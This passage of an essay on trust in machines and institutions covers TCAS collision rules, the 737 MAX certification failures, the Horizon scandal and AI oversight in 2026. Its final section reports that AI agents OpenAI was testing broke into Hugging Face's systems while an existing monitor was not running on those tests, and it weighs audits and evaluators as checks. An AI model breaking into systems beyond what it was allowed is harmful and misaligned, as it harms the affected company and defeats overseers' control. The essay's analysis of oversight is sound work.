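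The machine should have precedence because it coordinates the two planes directly and updates their positions more often than a controller's radar does. It isn't always better informed, since it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. But a fixed rule of following the machine lets the DHL crew predict what the Russian crew will do without knowing them, their airline or their opinion of computers. Zucker described this kind of assurance, a shared expectation among strangers.

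The rule that pilots follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller had to come from above, because no crew could have created it alone. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. Working for the same airline had not ensured that both crews would follow the same source.

Engineers later also updated TCAS to handle cases where pilots break the rule to obey it. The new version is better at detecting that another aircraft isn't following its order, and can respond by reversing the order it gave its own aircraft.

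### The Boeing 737 MAX: four guardians and one analysis

The passengers on a new airliner rely on its pilots, who rely on the airline's training and manuals. The airline relies on the regulator's certificate, and the regulator relies heavily on the manufacturer. This chain failed twice with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

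The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in those conditions. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

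According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (September 2020), Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation of the 737 MAX's new software within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the software inconspicuous. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and it would have owed Southwest Airlines a million dollars a plane if that proved false.

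The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets certain Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf. Shapiro calls this kind of self-regulation an institutionalised conflict of interest. She also gives the argument for it, that inspectors inside a company know its products better and can watch them every day. Both points applied at Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of those employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know about these changes when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

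Lion Air could not warn its pilots about software that the manual didn't describe. A cockpit alert was supposed to show when the two sensors disagreed, but on most MAX planes it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They regained control with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the crew's written report left out important details, including the warning that had shaken the control column for most of the flight. The next pilots therefore had a record that a few instruments had disagreed, but they also needed to know that the plane had been pushing its nose down.

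Approvals from several institutions protect passengers less when they all rest on the same analysis. Suppose that a manufacturer, a regulator and an airline each miss 10 percent of dangerous defects. If they check independently, one defect in a thousand gets past all three. If the regulator and the airline both accept the manufacturer's analysis, one in ten does. The certificate looks the same in both cases, and more signatures on it would add protection only if the signers had done their own tests.

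The first crash gave the regulator evidence that didn't come from Boeing. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA left the planes in service while Boeing worked on the software. It again relied on pilots as the last safeguard, assuming they could carry out a directive that told them how to respond. The Ethiopian crew knew of the directive and switched off the electric controls that MCAS was using, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand.

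The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots have to train for it in a simulator. The FAA had also taken back from Boeing the right to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. That is a fairly good way to restore trust gradually, because the FAA can compare the planes certified in its own weeks with those certified in Boeing's.

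### Horizon: believing the software over the people

The pilots at Überlingen had seconds to choose between a person and a machine, while the British Post Office had more than a decade. From 1999, it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of these branches as their own small businesses, soon reported that Horizon was showing shortfalls in their tills. The Post Office demanded that they make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. Some went to prison, and many lost their savings and homes.

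Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, as Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court in December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, mostly sub-postmasters. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to show that there had been none. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

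An accounting system, like the ward's alarms, can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. If 20 of 10,000 branch managers steal in a given year, and the software shows a false shortfall at 1 percent of the honest managers' branches, five out of six managers with a reported shortfall are innocent. Unlike the nurse, who learned to doubt the alarm, the Post Office came to distrust its managers rather than the software.

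English law made this worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who used a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the requirement impractical. Courts then presumed, under common law, that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants could challenge this presumption, but the evidence they needed was in Fujitsu's error logs, which they often didn't know existed. In 2013 one of the Post Office's lawyers advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of. The Court of Appeal did not begin to quash convictions until 2021.

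The sub-postmasters couldn't easily pool what they knew. Many have said that the helpline told them nobody else had the problem. A thief would blame the computer too, so one complaint is weak evidence, but independent complaints add up. If each complaint is one and a half times more likely when the software is defective than when it is sound, seven independent complaints raise a 20 percent suspicion of a defect to 81 percent. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. The Post Office and Fujitsu had received far more complaints than that, and only they could have added them all up.

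The least trusted participants in this institution were people, the sub-postmasters, and they were often right. The Post Office discarded their reports, which were the best evidence it had about its own software, so the faults lasted longer. Their low standing therefore strongly affected the outcome, though not by leading others to hold back effort, as in the weakest-link games. Better-calibrated trust among the sub-postmasters would have changed little, because they already distrusted Horizon and had to use it anyway.

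The case also bears on Schneier's argument, because the state-owned Post Office ruined people through contracts, courts and criminal law, which are supposed to let strangers trust one another. Law gives people a reason to rely on a machine only if it also gives them a way to show that the machine is wrong.

Reform of the presumption has been slow. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on how criminal courts should treat records that software generates, but a call for evidence does not itself change the law. Restoring section 69 unchanged would be awkward because almost every prosecution now involves a computer. The ministry therefore proposed to leave material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages, out of the reform and to concentrate on software that produces new information. That is a sensible distinction. A rule requiring the owner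 of such software to disclose its known faults would have helped the sub-postmasters more than any general certificate of reliability.

### What can outsiders verify about AI in 2026?

AI developers are now building similar arrangements, mostly for themselves. The need became clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that a monitor it already used on its released models would have caught the first signs more than a day before the breach. It wasn't running the monitor on those tests. An auditor would have needed to ask where the monitor was running and who read its warnings, because asking only whether OpenAI had one would have produced an accurate and reassuring answer.

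OpenAI responded by withdrawing permissions and restoring them in stages. Axios reported a two-week pause in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, it released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations first. Later that month, it announced a further pause after another incident, and the Associated Press reported that training would resume once OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards.

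Gradual steps can build justified trust, as they did in the coordination game with rising stakes, if others can see how each step went. Customers can see who has access to a released model, but not whether a training run has stopped or what result led OpenAI to restart it. The FAA decided when Boeing had earned back some of its authority, whereas OpenAI itself decided when to restart its training.

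Outside evaluators could narrow that gap. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation of the July incident, so readers could compare its account with OpenAI's. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

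An embedded evaluator can see things that no published test would reveal, such as which safeguards staff have switched off this week. But like the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA, she sits among the people she assesses and may depend on them for access. How much outsiders learn from her will depend on terms that a general promise leaves open: whether she can choose what to examine, publish an unwelcome finding without the company's approval, and keep her job afterwards.

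Audits required by law, as in Illinois, are harder to abandon than a promise. But the legal duty alone lets an outsider verify little more than that an audit took place. An auditor may check whether a company followed its own safety plan but not whether the plan was any good, just as an inspector can confirm that a hospital has a protocol for its triage program even if the program ranks patients badly. Shapiro's doubts about accountants apply in full if the company also chooses and pays the auditor.

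The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*) and other outlets. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

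| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access restored in stages | Who can use a released model, and from when | Whether internal pauses happened, and what justified ending them |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish | That they saw everything relevant and could report it |
| Audits required by law | That an audit took place | That the auditor was independent and tested the right things, unless the findings are public |
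| The White House accord | Who signed, and whether a company names an auditor and a committee | That the controls work, and that the company will keep them when they become costly |

The right-hand column would shrink most if companies had to report incidents and known faults to someone who could compare them across the industry. Much like a sub-postmaster in 2005, a hospital that buys a triage program built on one of these models can see its own errors but cannot tell whether other hospitals have had the same ones.
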